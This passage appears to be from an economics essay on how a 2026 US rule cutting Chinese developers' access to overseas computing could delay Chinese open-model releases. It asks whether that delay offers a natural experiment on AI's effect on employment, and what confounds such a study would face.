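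Losing access to overseas computing could slow the release of Chinese open models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot AI expects the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or more if it loses all such access. Z.AI had planned to release its large GLM-5.5 model in November, but the launch could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

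The rule is promising for research because it was not meant to influence hiring at American or European companies. It also restricts Chinese developers, who supply most of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter, without directly restricting the American developers of closed models. Researchers could compare companies that relied heavily on Chinese open models before November 2026 with similar companies that relied on closed ones. As new open models become scarcer, employment at the first group should rise relative to the second if openness displaces work, and fall relative to it if openness creates jobs on balance.

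But the slowdown has more than one cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making it harder for other developers to distill their models, which means training new models on their answers. One of the newspaper's sources says these safeguards had already helped delay GLM-5.5. Researchers could still study the combined slowdown, but they couldn't treat November 19 as its starting date. They would also have to check whether the safeguards made the closed models less useful to ordinary customers.

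The rule may also make computing cheaper for everyone else. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. That fall may have had other causes, but cheaper rentals would lower the cost of running existing open models just as new ones became scarcer. The two changes could have opposite effects on a company's decision to automate.

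The interruption might also be too small to detect. Companies can keep using every model already published, so a six-month delay only deprives them of the next model's improvements. Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, four days after the rule took effect, and says it performs as well as models about three to four times its size. American and European developers could fill the remaining gap with their own open models.

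A convincing study would therefore have to measure how far each release fell behind its planned date, how much better the delayed model was than the available alternatives, and what companies paid for hosting in the meantime. It would also need data on each company's use of Chinese open models before the rule, including on its own servers, and payroll records from before and after. Even job postings won't cover the first six months until late May 2027.
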